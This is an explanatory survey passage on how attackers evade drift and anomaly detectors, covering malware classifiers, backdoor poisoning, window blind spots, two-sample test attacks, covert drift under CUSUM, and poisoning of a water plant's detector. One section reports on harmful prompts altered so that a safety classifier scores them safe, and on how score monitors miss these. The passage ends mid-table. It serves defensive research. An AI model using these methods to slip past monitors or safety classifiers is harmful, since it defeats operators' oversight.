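### Fooling a malware classifier and a drift detector together

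Yang and colleagues studied this problem with Windows programs from the Bodmas collection and Android apps from Androzoo. The defender used a neural network to classify files and either CADE or Transcendent to detect drift. An analyst inspected the 500 most drifted files from a later month, so an attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the file was not among those 500.

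| | Bodmas | Androzoo |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | January 2007 to September 2019 | 2019 |
| Training files (malware / harmless) | 4,741 / 17,565 | 4,542 / 40,947 |
| Later month | November 2019 | February 2020 |
| Files in that month | 6,212 | 4,103 |
| Share the analyst inspected | 8% | 12% |

Few companies could inspect so large a share of the files they receive, so in this respect the test was hard on the attacker.

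The attacker worked with surrogate models built on a tenth of the training data. To keep the programs working, the attacker could raise feature values but not lower them. The attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 Bodmas features, but the experimenters assumed that an attacker could add any of the 16,978 Androzoo features. They looked for a single change that would work on all malware and averaged the results over 30 runs. Changes tailored to each file gave similar results.

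They prepared the change using either a copy of the classifier, aiming for a "harmless" label, or a copy of CADE's network, aiming to bring malware close to the centre of the harmless class. Both methods worked well against the classifier alone, and larger changes generally worked better. The table gives the percentage of malware that the classifier labelled harmless. The last column is for the smaller of two copies of CADE's network.

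| Data and limit on the change | Prepared on a copy of the classifier | Prepared on a copy of CADE's network |
|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, 0.25 per feature | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| Bodmas, 0.5 per feature | 97.6 | 92.5 |
| Bodmas, 1 per feature | 100 | 95.6 |
| Androzoo, 50 features | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Androzoo, 100 features | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| Androzoo, 200 features | 98.3 | 95.3 |
| Androzoo, 500 features | 98.9 | 95.4 |

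### Why a larger change can fail

With CADE in place, making an already large change larger could lower the combined success rate. Large feature values create patterns that were absent from the training data of CADE's network, and the network places such files far from the centre of the harmless class. The classifier's confidence that the file is harmless rises, but CADE ranks the file among the most drifted, so the analyst finds it.

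Success declined faster when the attacker had prepared the change on a surrogate, a copy of the classifier, because that method ignores the distance from the centre. The decline was not always permanent. On Androzoo, success with some surrogates fell when the attacker went from 50 to 100 features but could rise again at 200, when the attacker also had a wider choice of features.

Transcendent can miss the files that CADE catches. It measures how far a file lies from the boundary between malware and harmless software, and turns this into a share $p_y$ for each class $y$, the proportion of that class's training files that look at least as odd as the new one. For a predicted class $\hat{y}$ its score is

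$$p_{\hat{y}} \left(1 - \max_{y \neq \hat{y}} p_y\right),$$

and a low score means drift. Imagine both detectors working on a single line, with the boundary at 0 and the harmless training files clustered around +2, typically 0.5 from that centre. A heavily altered malware file lands at +6. It is eight times as far from the centre as a typical harmless file, so CADE ranks it as drifted. But it is also further from the boundary than any harmless training file, so Transcendent treats it as an excellent example of harmless software and gives it the highest possible score, 1.

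This also changes which preparation works best. When Transcendent runs on CADE's network, large changes prepared on a copy of the classifier could do better than changes aimed at the harmless centre, because the large changes push files far into the region the classifier labels harmless.

### Why more poisoning can lower success

Yang and colleagues also let the attacker plant files in the retraining data. They assumed that a human check labelled every planted file correctly, so the attacker could only submit harmless software. Each planted file carried the same pattern, which the attacker later added to malware. In this attack, called a clean-label backdoor, the attacker tried to make the retrained model associate the pattern with harmless software but otherwise work normally.

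Attacks on the classifier alone needed only a small number of planted files. On Bodmas, 100 files gave success rates of 87 to 100 per cent, depending on the surrogate, and 1,000 gave 91 to 100 per cent. On Androzoo, 500 files gave more than 99 per cent.

When the defender also retrained CADE, or Transcendent running on CADE's network, planting more files sometimes lowered the combined success rate. CADE's network must keep similar files together, but it must also be able to reconstruct each file from its position, so different files need different positions. Room near the centre of the harmless files is limited, and as the number of planted files grows, the network learns to put files with the pattern further out. Malware with the pattern is then also placed further out, where it looks drifted.

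The measured distances support this explanation only in part. On Bodmas, when CADE's network described each file with 8 numbers and the attacker prepared the pattern on a surrogate of the same shape, the average distance from the harmless centre rose from 1.15 with 100 planted files to 2.33 with 1,000. With 128 numbers per file, which leaves more room, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. On Androzoo, it rose even with 128 numbers, from 1.72 with 500 planted files to 2.39 with 4,000. Androzoo has more files and many more features, so even the larger network may have had too little room.

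The experiment assumed that every file added for retraining came from the attacker. In practice, the training set would also draw on other unusual files, and an attacker could not easily control how many planted files got in.

### What a detector of a different design adds

Attacks on Transcendent succeeded much more often when it used the classifier's own internal features than when it used CADE's network. The classifier's training had not forced it to keep harmless files and malware far apart, so a change that fooled it could more easily satisfy the detector too. This comparison is the clearest evidence that design matters, and the image results also support it, since OSAD's detector was much harder to fool when the attack targeted its classifier.

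A separate design therefore makes an attack harder but does not guarantee detection. The decline at large sizes only affects an attacker who makes too large a change, and one with a good surrogate could stop earlier. Yang and colleagues also prepared each change on one surrogate at a time. An attacker who targeted the classifier and CADE together might find changes that work against both, but the study's results do not show how often that would succeed.

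In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) combined evasion with an effort to stay inconspicuous. Their attacker had full access to a Bodmas classifier with over 95 per cent accuracy, and some versions of the attack penalised differences between the altered files and the originals. They compared the classifier's scores for altered and unaltered malware using the population stability index (PSI). Analysts commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as a negligible change and one above 0.25 as a major change.

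With very small changes, the PSI was as low as 0.0001, but only about 3 per cent of the malware passed as harmless. That share was the same when the permitted change was ten times larger, so the classifier would probably have missed most of these files without any changes. With the largest changes in the main comparison, 72 per cent passed and the average PSI was 0.51. One of the penalties reduced the PSI to 0.38, but also reduced the share that passed to 53 per cent.

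The two figures rise together because this kind of monitor uses the same scores that the attacker has to change. However, Acharya and Zhang compared malware only with malware, and an operator does not know in advance which files are malicious. If one file in twenty were altered malware, the other nineteen would hide most of the shift.

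## Can a batch or stream change without an alarm?

A batch or stream can change completely without an alarm if the detector's statistic is unaffected by the change, or if the windows it compares average the change away. Hinder and colleagues studied both weaknesses in their 2025 work on attacks and proved which changes a given set of windows will hide. An attacker who can exploit neither weakness may still be able to avoid an alarm by altering the inputs until they match the reference data, or by diluting them with enough ordinary traffic.

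### Differences that a statistic cannot register

Separate KS tests on each feature miss a change in how the features are related. For example, a bank might run one KS test on payment size and another on account age. In its reference data, large payments come from old accounts and small payments from new ones. A fraudster could send large payments from new accounts and balance them with small payments from old accounts, so that neither feature's distribution changes.

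| Kind of payment | Reference | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Large, old account | 50 | 0 |
| Small, new account | 50 | 0 |
| Large, new account | 0 | 50 |
| Small, old account | 0 | 50 |

Half the payments are still large and half the accounts are still new, so the KS distance is 0 for both features. But no payment in the window is of a kind that occurs in the reference data.

MMD detects the change. Take a kernel that equals 1 for two payments of the same kind, 0.5 if they differ in one feature and 0.25 if they differ in both. Within each sample, half the pairs match and half differ in both features, so the average similarity is 0.625. Every payment in the window differs from every reference payment in exactly one feature, so the average similarity between the samples is 0.5. This gives

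$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.625 + 0.625 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.25,$$

whereas two samples with the same mix would give about 0.

Other common statistics have similar gaps. A detector that tracks a model's error rate can miss a change that doesn't affect that rate, and Hinder and colleagues say that attackers can exploit this in many cases. A detector that measures distances inside a neural network has the weakness described in the last section. MMD with a suitable kernel has no such gap in principle, since it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

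A monitor that uses only a classifier's scores has a more serious problem, because an attack that fools the classifier also changes the scores. Leong tested such monitors on 22 harmful prompts. An automated search had added text to each prompt until DeBERTa, a small safety classifier, scored it as safe. A monitor on DeBERTa's scores raised an alarm in 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3, a much larger classifier, gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, against 0.05 for ordinary prompts, and a monitor on its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All the runs reused the same 22 prompts, and a length limit cut the added text off four of them, so these counts are a poor guide to real detection rates.

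When the reference data are mostly harmless, the better the attack works on the classifier, the more the scores resemble the reference. Acharya and Zhang found the reverse when the reference data contained only malware.

### Changes that the windows average away

A detector can miss a change because of how its windows are chosen, even if its statistic is perfect. Suppose a detector compares the latest 100 inputs with the 100 before them, and moves both windows forward one input at a time. An attacker sends 50 inputs of type A, then 50 of type B, and keeps alternating. A window that starts with the first A holds 50 of each type. One that starts 20 inputs later holds 30 A, 50 B and another 20 A, which is also 50 of each. Every window has the same mix, so the detector finds no difference, although the source switches completely every 50 inputs.

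The theorem of Hinder and colleagues covers all patterns of this sort. It concerns an ideal detector that has unlimited data and uses a distance that is zero only for identical distributions. Pick any kind of input, such as payments over €1,000, and let $f(t)$ be its share of the data at time $t$. If data arrive at a steady rate, the detector stays silent if and only if

$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} f(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} f(t)\,dt$$

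for every kind of input and every pair of windows $W_1$ and $W_2$ that it compares, where $|W|$ is the length of a window. In other words, each kind of input must have the same average share in both windows. The choice of distance does not appear in the condition, so a better statistic cannot help.

A constant $f$ always satisfies the condition, and if every share is constant there is no drift. The blind spot consists of the solutions that vary. For two adjacent sliding windows of length $l$, the averages stay equal as both windows move forward only if

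$$f(t+l) - f(t) = f(t) - f(t-l).$$

The share must therefore change by the same amount from each window length to the next. A share must stay between 0 and 1, so in an endless stream that amount must be zero, and the pattern repeats with period $l$. In a short stream the amount can be nonzero, and an attacker can start with a tiny oscillation and steadily increase it.

A detector with a fixed reference misses streams that repeat at intervals of the window's length, if their average matches the reference. A detector with a growing reference misses only changes in the initial stretch before comparisons begin, and only if the mix then stays constant at the same average. Detectors that run a comparison only after each whole new chunk of data are weaker, because the order of inputs within a chunk doesn't affect the result.

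All these streams keep the average mix the same, so an attacker can change when familiar kinds of input arrive but cannot introduce a new kind. If the windows cover a full day, a fraudster could still benefit by moving the day's usual number of suspicious transfers into the hours when no reviewer is on duty. However, they would need to control the timing of much of the stream, which is difficult on a service with many other users.

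### Which streams each detector misses

Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, with 1,000 inputs in each stream and 500 runs for each setting. The detector used MMD and a window of 100 inputs. They recorded the lowest p-value in each stream. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The table gives the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the runs, and 0.00 means the detector found strong evidence of drift.

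| Stream | Fixed reference of 100 | Fixed reference of 150 | Growing reference, from 100 | Sliding reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 100 inputs | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Varies for 100 inputs, then keeps a constant mix | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |
| Varies for 150 inputs, then keeps a constant mix | 0.00 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The detector with a fixed reference of 150 inputs detects the periodic stream that the one with a reference of 100 misses. In the alternating example, the first 100 inputs hold 50 of each type, as does every later window. The first 150 hold 100 A and 50 B, so two-thirds of the reference is A, compared with half of each later window. But a longer reference is not always better. The detector with a reference of 150 missed the stream that varied for 150 inputs, while the one with a reference of 100 detected it.

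The high p-values are themselves suspicious. Repeating a test along a stream should give some low p-values by chance, but with a sliding reference the lowest value in a periodic stream was usually between 0.27 and 0.39, because the windows matched each other more closely than random samples would. An operator could in principle look for streams that are too regular, but Hinder and colleagues did not test this.

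An operator can also combine two detectors, so that a stream escapes only if both miss it. If one compares adjacent windows of 100 inputs and the other compares adjacent windows of 150, a stream has to repeat every 50 inputs to escape both. The alternating stream repeats only every 100, so the second detector can find 100 A and 50 B in one window and 50 A and 100 B in the next. A stream that switches between A and B every 25 inputs would still escape, because it repeats every 50.

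The window lengths must be chosen well. In theory, detectors with windows of 100 and 101 inputs share no blind spot, but in the alternating stream, two adjacent windows of 101 differ by at most one input, which no test would detect. Combining a detector that uses a sliding reference with one that uses a growing reference works better. Only a stream with no drift at all satisfies the conditions for both, and at least one of the two detected each stream in the simulation. Each added detector also increases false alarms unless the operator raises the thresholds.

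Hinder and colleagues describe block-based detectors, which look for any change inside a single window instead of comparing the averages of two. They say window patterns cannot fool these detectors.

Operators can choose a detector's window length so that it ignores expected changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand differs between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. With one-day windows, the detector raised alarms at weekends, but with one-week windows it mainly found the leak, because the weekly cycle averaged out. Water theft on a weekly schedule would also average out after the first week, making it harder to detect.

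In the version of their paper published at ESANN, a European neural networks conference, Hinder and colleagues caution that such streams "might be numerically unstable" and leave the question to later work. The attacker can balance the windows exactly only by knowing their length and if nobody else disturbs the sequence. But a real detector tolerates small differences, so an exact balance isn't necessary. If the windows hold 120 inputs instead of 100, the mix in the alternating stream differs between windows by at most 20 inputs in 120, or 16.7 per cent. The KS threshold for a single test at a 5 per cent false alarm rate is then 17.5 per cent, so the stream would typically pass even if A and B had completely different scores. With windows of 125 inputs, the difference reaches 20 per cent and exceeds the threshold.

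### Altering a whole batch

An attacker who cannot control the timing may be able to alter the inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, started with pairs of samples that a test could easily tell apart. They then changed every item in the second sample slightly, by no more than $\varepsilon$ per value, until the test treated the two samples as the same. The attack adjusts all the items together, in up to 50 small steps, to minimise

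$$\hat{F} = \frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2}{\hat{\sigma}},$$

the measured difference divided by an estimate of its sampling variation. The attacker may not know which test the operator uses, so the attack can minimise a weighted sum of such ratios for several tests at once.

Xu and colleagues also derived a limit on how much detection power an attack can remove. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. In simplified form, their theorem states that with high probability

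$$\text{power} \geq \Phi\left[\sqrt{n}\,(F^* - a) - b\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d} - c\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, $n$ is the number of inputs the operator tests, $d$ is the number of features, and $F^*$ is the best ratio any permitted kernel could reach without an attack. The term $a$ shrinks with more training data, $b$ is larger for kernels that react sharply to small changes, and $c$ rises as the operator permits fewer false alarms. Larger alterations and more features therefore lower the guaranteed power. But the theorem gives only a minimum for the power, so it does not prove that any attack will succeed.

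The guarantee also overstates how well the operator can detect an attack. Its attack term hardly grows with $n$, which implies that enough data will always restore detection. But if two sets of numbers have the same spread, one centred on 0 and the other on 1, an attacker who can lower each number by 1 can make the second set match the first exactly, and no amount of data will reveal a difference. The proof treats the average effect of the alterations as negligible, which is true only as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

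The table gives the experimental results as the percentage of cases in which the tests detected a real difference, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per test. The learned kernel is a version of MMD that uses a neural network to measure similarity. In the six-test column, an alarm from any one test counts as a detection. Without an attack, both the learned kernel and the six tests together detected the difference every time.

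| Data | Inputs per sample | Learned kernel, attacked | Six tests, attacked | Robust kernel, no attack | Robust kernel, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (artificial clusters) | 100 | 13 | 85 | 100 | 19 |
| HDGM (artificial clusters, more features) | 3,000 | 26 | 73 | 61 | 0 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 5,000 | 3 | 42 | 53 | 23 |
| MNIST | 500 | 9 | 21 | 100 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 19 | 43 | 100 | 91 |

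On the Higgs data, the learned-kernel test raised an alarm in only 3 per cent of attacked cases. Its false alarm rate was set at 5 per cent, so it flagged attacked samples about as rarely as it would flag samples with no shift.

The robust kernel is the defence that Xu and colleagues propose. They train it much as Chen and colleagues train ALOE, but on whole samples:

$$\hat{\theta} \approx \arg\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\tilde{S}}\,\hat{F}(S_{\text{ref}}, \tilde{S}; k_\theta),$$

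where $\tilde{S}$ ranges over all permitted alterations of the second sample. It worked very well on the two image collections and poorly elsewhere. On HDGM and Higgs, the robust kernel missed many differences even without an attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had too little training data and that the altered examples were too hard to learn from. Even the image results may be optimistic, because the attack had to fool the robust kernel and six other tests at once. An attacker who concentrated on the robust kernel might do better.

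Attackers without the operator's kernel settings and training data did worse. When the attacker used surrogate tests on MNIST, the six tests had a combined power of 75 per cent, compared with 21 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge. Single tests remained much weaker, and the learned kernel detected only 56 per cent of cases. The attack still reduced detection when the operator used a fresh reference sample from the same source, so keeping the exact sample secret would offer limited protection.

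In these experiments the attacker altered every input in the sample. On a service with many users, an attacker usually controls only some of the inputs in a window and would be less able to cancel out a difference. Xu and colleagues leave attacks that alter fewer inputs to future research. They also note that their method needs a lot of memory for large samples and requires someone to set the weights for the different tests by hand.

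### A test that learns from the incoming batch

Whether MMD detects altered inputs also depends on how the operator sets it up. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that an MMD test could not distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got the same result, but blamed the test's design.

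They found three faults. The kernel compared raw pixels, which measures image similarity poorly. Earlier researchers had not tuned the kernel's width, which determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The usual method of setting the threshold, by shuffling the two samples together, assumes that the inputs are independent. If an attacker makes several altered images from one original, those images are not independent, and the test can raise far more false alarms than the operator intended.

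Their new test, SAMMD, uses the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \left[(1-c)\,s(x,y) + c\right]q(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures similarity in the second-to-last layer of a classifier and $q$ measures similarity in the raw images. In their comparison of layers, this was where altered and ordinary images differed most. The small constant $c$ ensures that the distance is zero only for identical distributions. SAMMD tunes the kernel on part of the incoming batch and tests the rest. It replaces the shuffling with a method that allows for dependent inputs.

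Gao and colleagues tried six attacks on batches of 500 images, changing each pixel value by up to eight brightness steps. SAMMD had the highest detection rate of the tests they compared, including when only some of the images were altered. It still worked when the attacker had prepared the images using a different classifier from the one that supplied the features.

They then tested an attacker who knew about SAMMD. When they optimised the attack only to minimise the test's ratio, 89 per cent of the images still fooled the classifier. When they optimised it to fool the classifier as well, only 61 per cent did, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary attack. SAMMD detected the altered batches in both cases. As in the malware experiments, trying to avoid detection made the main attack less effective.

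The two papers are compatible because their attackers had different goals. Gao and colleagues studied images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier, and these alterations leave traces in the classifier's features. Xu and colleagues had no classifier to fool, so they could use all of the permitted change to remove an existing difference. Three researchers worked on both papers.

Another difference is that SAMMD tunes its kernel after the batch arrives. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the tests learned their kernels in advance, so the attacker could study a fixed target. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker can therefore target only a version of SAMMD with fixed settings, so they attacked that version. A better attacker might predict the tuning and prepare for it. Xu and colleagues did not include SAMMD among their six tests, so their results do not show whether it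 would withstand their kind of attack.

### Diluting the change

The simplest method is dilution, which means hiding a few harmful inputs among ordinary traffic. In Leong's main experiment, which did not involve dilution, the KS monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 streams, although some alarms came before the change. The average delay ranged from 24 to 94 inputs, depending on the classifier and the kind of change.

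Leong then simulated streams of 5,000 inputs with a constant small share of shifted traffic, to find the smallest share that each detector would catch in at least 80 per cent of streams. The comparison included KS with a 100-score window, CUSUM, and EWMA, a running average that gives less weight to older scores.

| Detector | Smallest share detected | Average delay at that share | Average delay at 12 per cent shifted |
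|---|---|---|---|
| KS, 100 scores | 20% | 365 inputs | 1,421 inputs |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 inputs | 88 inputs |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 inputs | 97 inputs |

KS detected only 55 per cent of the streams in which 12 per cent of the traffic had shifted, while CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time, detected all of them. The experiment tested no share below 4 per cent, so CUSUM's real limit could be lower.

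An attacker who dilutes the shifted traffic from 12 to 4 per cent gets about three times as many harmful inputs past CUSUM before the alarm, but has to wait ten times as long. At 12 per cent, the alarm comes after 88 inputs, of which about 11 are shifted. At 4 per cent, it comes after 931 inputs, of which about 37 are shifted. Against KS, an attacker sending 12 per cent shifted traffic would get about 170 harmful inputs through on average before an alarm, and nearly half the streams would produce no alarm.

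These figures come from a single-author preprint, and the dilution test used simulated scores. Leong drew the shifted scores from a truncated normal distribution with parameters based on DeBERTa's scores for paraphrased harmful prompts. Every detector also started exactly when the change began, which no operator could arrange. The false alarm rates differed slightly, at 8 per cent for KS, 6 per cent for CUSUM and 4 per cent for EWMA. Leong had planned 100 shifted streams for each share but ran 20, so a measured detection rate of 80 per cent could reflect a true rate from about 58 to 92 per cent.

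A separate test used DeBERTa's actual scores and gradually raised the share of harmful prompts over 50 inputs. KS detected 67 to 87 per cent of streams when the share levelled off at 20 per cent, and 33 to 57 per cent when it levelled off at 15 per cent, depending on which of three methods set the threshold. This supports the estimate that KS needs about a fifth of the traffic to shift. An earlier version of the preprint gave much lower rates for KS, which Leong could not reproduce and has since withdrawn.

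Varied ordinary traffic makes diluted attacks harder to detect. Leong collected 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversation, creative writing and computer code, and ran the KS monitor on DeBERTa's scores for them. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent, the 5.4-fold increase mentioned earlier. Recalibrating on mixed traffic would raise the threshold, so an attacker could send more attack prompts without triggering an alarm. Leong ran this test on only one classifier and describes the evidence on CUSUM under mixed traffic as conflicting, so CUSUM's advantage in the dilution test may not carry over to a real service.

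## How much harm can an attacker do below the alarm threshold?

An attacker can often avoid an alarm by making a smaller change and keeping it up for longer. A supplier who adds 1 per cent to every invoice may take more than one who doubles a single bill. But a change can also be too small to be worth making, so some intermediate size does the most harm before the alarm. In their 2025 paper on covert adversaries, Ramtin and colleagues worked out how that size depends on the false alarm rate when the attacker faces a CUSUM detector.

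### The best size for a hidden change

The attacker in this model knows $\gamma$, the average time between false alarms that the operator requires. The attacker chooses the strength $\mu$ of a steady drift, measured against random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time, and maintains the drift until the alarm sounds. The damage is $\mu$ multiplied by the mean detection delay.

The delay follows from the formulas in the first section, $T_{\text{false}} = \frac{2}{\mu^2}(e^h - h - 1)$ for the mean time to a false alarm and $T_{\text{delay}} = \frac{2}{\mu^2}(e^{-h} + h - 1)$ for the mean delay, where $h$ is the alarm threshold. The operator sets $h$ so that $T_{\text{false}} = \gamma$, which means that

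$$e^h - h - 1 = \frac{\gamma\mu^2}{2}.$$

The threshold therefore depends only on the product $\gamma\mu^2$. Dividing the second formula by the first gives the delay as a share of $\gamma$:

$$\frac{T_{\text{delay}}}{\gamma} = \frac{e^{-h} + h - 1}{e^h - h - 1}.$$

Suppose the attacker sets $\mu = c/\sqrt{\gamma}$ for some constant $c$. Then $\gamma\mu^2 = c^2$, so $h$ is the same for every $\gamma$, and the delay is a fixed share $k$ of $\gamma$. The damage is

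$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\gamma}} \times k\gamma = ck\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

Ramtin and colleagues showed that when $\gamma$ is large, no other way of scaling the drift does more damage. A much stronger drift causes an alarm too early. A much weaker one lasts for nearly the whole time $\gamma$, by which point a false alarm would come anyway, but it does little damage in that time.

A rough argument gives the same answer. Over a time $T$, the noise typically moves about $\sqrt{T}$ from its starting point, while the drift adds $\mu T$. The drift begins to stand out when the two are equal, at $T = 1/\mu^2$, and by then it has done damage of $1/\mu$. A weaker drift therefore does more damage, until $1/\mu^2$ reaches $\gamma$. At that point $\mu = 1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ and the damage is $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

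The table applies the formulas to $\gamma = 10{,}000$. The figures are fresh arithmetic and do not come from the paper.

| Drift $\mu$ | Threshold $h$ | Mean delay | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.52 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.033 | 2.15 | 2,330 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 9,370 | 9 |

The most damaging drift is about 0.033. It is 30 times weaker than a drift of 1 but does five times as much damage, because it lasts about 155 times as long. The attacker doesn't need to know $\gamma$ precisely. An attacker whose estimate is ten times too large or too small will choose a drift of about 0.01 or 0.1, and still do nearly three-quarters of the maximum damage or more.

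Raising $\gamma$ to reduce false alarms increases the damage a hidden attacker can do much more than it increases detection delay, the usual measure of performance. When $\gamma$ goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the delay in detecting a drift of 1 rises from 15 to 24 units, while the most damage a hidden attacker can do rises from 77 to 768.

The calculation also assumes that the first alarm ends the attack. But this detector raises an alarm every 10,000 units even when nothing is wrong, so reviewers used to false alarms may dismiss a real one and let the attack continue. However, the attacker's best drift causes an alarm about every 2,330 units, so an operator who counts alarms would eventually notice that they had become about four times as frequent.

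### What the result assumes

The formulas favour the operator by assuming that $\mu$ is known in advance, when a real operator has to guess it. Suppose the operator tunes CUSUM for a drift of 1, with the threshold of 8.52 from the table, and the attacker uses a drift of 0.08. Data with a drift of 0.08 look more like normal data than like data with a drift of 1, so each new observation lowers the sum on average. A similar calculation then gives a delay of about 3,600 units and damage of about 289, almost four times the maximum in the table.

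The detector also needs an exact description of normal data. An operator who estimates the normal average from 1,000 reference values, each with a variance of 1, will typically be off by about 0.032, which is almost as large as the attacker's best drift. Depending on its direction, an error of this size would cause extra false alarms or hide much of the attack.

The attacker is assumed to choose one strength and keep it fixed. This assumption simplifies the analysis but may underestimate some attackers. An attacker who could see the whole stream could run the same calculation as the detector and pause whenever the sum came close to the threshold. During the pause the sum would tend to fall back towards zero, and the attacker could then resume.

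The first paper also covers only continuous noise. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied observations that arrive one at a time. No exact formulas exist for this case, because the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. They proved that, under certain conditions, the excess becomes negligible as the change becomes small. In that case

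$$T_{\text{false}} \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{K}, \qquad T_{\text{delay}} \approx \frac{e^{-h} + h - 1}{K},$$

where $K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the changed distribution differs from the normal one. (Its value depends on which distribution comes first, but in the cases they studied the two values are almost equal for small changes.) They checked the conditions for data that follow a bell curve and for exponential data, a common model of the time between events. For a bell curve whose average moves by $\mu$, $K$ is $\mu^2/2$, and the formulas match the earlier ones. An attacker who leaves the average alone and increases the variance can also do damage in proportion to $\sqrt{\gamma}$, if the damage is the total increase in variance.

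The second paper also shows that the largest total harm depends strongly on how harm is defined. If the harm per observation is $K^\rho$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the largest total grows as $\gamma^{1-\rho}$. Harm proportional to $\mu$ corresponds to $\rho = 1/2$, so the total again grows as the square root of $\gamma$. If even a small change does nearly as much harm as a large one, $\rho$ is close to 0 and the total grows almost in proportion to $\gamma$.

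When harm grows with the square of the change, an attacker does less total harm by keeping the change small to hide it. The total is $2(e^{-h} + h - 1)$, which increases with $h$ and so with $\mu$. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, a drift of 1 does a total harm of 15, while a drift of 0.033 does only 2.5. Some kinds of harm don't accumulate. A false water-level reading that is slightly too low may never make a tank overflow, however long it lasts. An attacker who needs a large change has to find some other way to get it past the detector.

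### Changing what the detector treats as normal

One way is to change the detector first. Operators retrain detectors on recent data to keep up with harmless drift, and they often leave out anything that raised an alarm. This seems cautious, but it lets in everything the attacker has kept below the threshold. After retraining, the detector accepts readings slightly further from the old normal, and the attacker can take the next step from there. Researchers call this a boiling frog attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly getting hotter. (Attackers can also poison a model through data that the detector has flagged, which the next section covers.)

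In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this kind of poisoning, and a defence against it, in detectors that monitor network traffic. These detectors use principal component analysis to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic across a network's links, and they treat traffic that doesn't fit those patterns as an anomaly. An attacker who plans to flood one route can send extra traffic along it beforehand, so that variation on that route becomes one of the normal patterns.

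In early experiments, such a detector missed 4 per cent of attacks when nobody had poisoned its data. Adding an average of 10 per cent more traffic to the links along the target route raised this to 24 per cent. An attacker who increased the traffic by 5 per cent a week for three weeks had an even chance of escaping detection. Using more patterns did not protect the detector.

The same problem arises when a shift detector protects another detector. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe a factory where a shift detector screens the data used to retrain an intrusion detector. If the shift detector also retrains itself as data arrive, an attacker can plant altered readings in successive time windows until the shift detector stops flagging them as drift.

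### Poisoning a water plant's detector

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how far an attacker could get with this method. In such a plant, sensors report measurements such as water levels to a small computer, which operates the pumps and valves. The detector checks whether the measurements fit together. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor for a whole stretch of $W$ readings:

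$$\min_{k}\,\max_{i}\,\lvert \hat{y}_{k,i} - y_{k,i} \rvert > \tau .$$

Here $y_{k,i}$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at time $k$, $\hat{y}_{k,i}$ is its reconstruction and $\tau$ is the threshold. A single good match within the stretch prevents an alarm.

The attacker controls one sensor and wants to send a false reading later, such as a low water level while the tank is full, to make the tank overflow. The attacker can't send different readings to the detector and the plant's computer. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. An attacker who didn't know the schedule could estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and leave more time than that between planted readings.

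The planted readings must meet three conditions. The detector must accept the planned false reading after retraining on them, must not raise an alarm for the planted readings themselves, and must not start raising alarms for ordinary data, because that would attract attention.

Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways of finding such readings. In the simpler one, the attacker starts with an ordinary signal and moves it part of the way towards the planned attack. If the new signal would cause an alarm, the attacker takes a shorter step; otherwise, the detector retrains on it and the attacker continues from there. The second method works backwards through the detector's training to calculate how changing the planted readings would alter the trained model, then uses the result to adjust them.

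Kravchik and colleagues first tested artificial wave signals that ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With sequences of 12 or more readings, the second method could make the detector accept a false reading 0.9 above the true one at the bottom of the wave, where the false value was still within the normal range. At the top, where any increase went outside that range, the detector accepted false readings only 0.35 to 0.4 above the true one. Large changes often required several times as much planted data as the original training set contained. With unlimited time, the attacker could get almost any change accepted, but the researchers note that natural drift could undo the poisoning and that a person might notice such a long attack.

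They then used data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The dataset records 51 sensor and equipment values every second over seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. They chose seven attacks that falsified a tank's water level. The table shows how many planted sequences the simpler method needed for detectors that examine sequences of 2 or 30 readings. They tested attacks 3, 16 and 31 with a stricter threshold of 0.1, and the others with 0.2.

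| Attack | False water level | Aim | Sequences of 2 | Sequences of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises 1 mm a second | Empty the tank | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | Jumps above the danger mark | Empty the tank | 1 | 15 |
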